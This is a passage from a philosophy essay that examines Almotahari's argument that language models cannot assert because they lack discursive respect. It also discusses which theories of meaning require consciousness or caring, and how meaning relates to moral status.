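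In one of Almotahari's examples, a man at a station asks a stranger who looks lost whether they need help finding something. The stranger says yes and starts to explain. The man replies that he was just curious, and wishes them luck. He has offered to cooperate and then walked away, which is rude and also suggests that he doesn't know how conversation works. With some steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

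1. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect for the hearer.
2. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives such respect owes it in return.
3. We owe language models no such respect.
4. So language models have no such respect for us, and are not cooperative speakers.
5. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best assertions do, which requires being able to cooperate.
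6. So language models cannot assert anything.

The third premise seems true of current chatbots. If you walk away while a friend is mid-sentence, you owe her an explanation, but if you close the browser tab while a chatbot is replying, you owe it nothing. Some users do feel that they should be polite to chatbots, but Almotahari compares them with players who dislike hurting a virtual dog they know isn't real. The players' pretence affects their feelings outside the game.

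In the fifth premise, Almotahari uses "assertion" only for a way of passing on knowledge in a joint inquiry, and accepts that very young children don't assert in this sense. A toddler who says "Train!" can still mean something, so the conclusion would not show that chatbots mean nothing.

The second premise is the weakest. Almotahari defends it by appeal to fairness, since someone who accepts another's cooperation and gives none back is "mooching". But you can mooch only off someone you can treat unfairly. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no respect because disrespect can't harm them by making them feel small or upsetting their self-image. That would explain why we may close the tab even if the chatbot had been giving our goals exactly the right weight. Similarly, the friend without experiences might take great trouble to get you to the right platform. If nothing could harm her, perhaps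 you would owe her nothing, but it wouldn't follow that she had been uncooperative.

Almotahari's best reply is that an attitude must create this obligation to count as respect. A state that weighed our goals but gave us no duties would lack something essential to respect, so calling it "quasi-respect" would not help. Almotahari also points out that unfairness needn't frustrate anyone's goals, since people can learn to accept unfair treatment. These are good points about people, who still have interests when they stop pressing them. But Darwall's definition includes only weighing and acting. If respect also requires that others can wrong the one who has it, the first premise becomes doubtful, because Grice required a cooperative speaker only to contribute what the conversation needed.

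Almotahari also questions whether language models know what sentences mean, and follows Michael Dummett in comparing truth with winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not fully grasp what winning is. Similarly, to grasp truth is to know how to aim at it in conversation, and Almotahari thinks this takes discursive respect. A lifelong swindler is a problem for this view, since he has to know which sentences are true in order to avoid them. Almotahari holds that liars exercise the same ability as honest speakers and exploit it. But then grasping truth depends on knowing how honest conversation works, and a machine might know that without being open to harm.

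### Where the two requirements apply

Accounts that explain sentence meaning by the history of words, such as Millikan's and Koch's, don't require a chatbot to be conscious or to care about anything. Grice's definition of speaker meaning doesn't mention consciousness or caring either, but it does require intentions. If all aboutness came from conscious experience, a machine without it could have no intentions of its own, and it would also lack the thought that Davis requires and the goal that Moore requires. Interpretationists require consciousness or caring only if they add one as a background condition.

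Having something at stake matters most in accounts that require a speaker to take on a commitment. Butlin and Viebahn require that losing credibility be bad for the speaker, and they treat consciousness as relevant mainly because it is one way of having interests. Brandom requires speakers to answer for what they say, and Haugeland would add that nobody can do that without caring whether it is right. Leighton's weaker notion of taking part in linguistic practice requires neither consciousness nor caring.

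Meaning something would not by itself give a machine moral status, in the sense that we could wrong it. If meaning requires only functions and goals, the friend without experiences means what she says about the train, but it is a further question whether anything can be good or bad for her. If a life goes well to the extent that one's desires are satisfied, things might go badly for her, since she could have unsatisfied desires. But if wellbeing depends only on pleasure and suffering, nothing can be good or bad for her. Moral status doesn't require meaning anything either, because we can wrong a newborn baby, who can't yet tell anyone anything.
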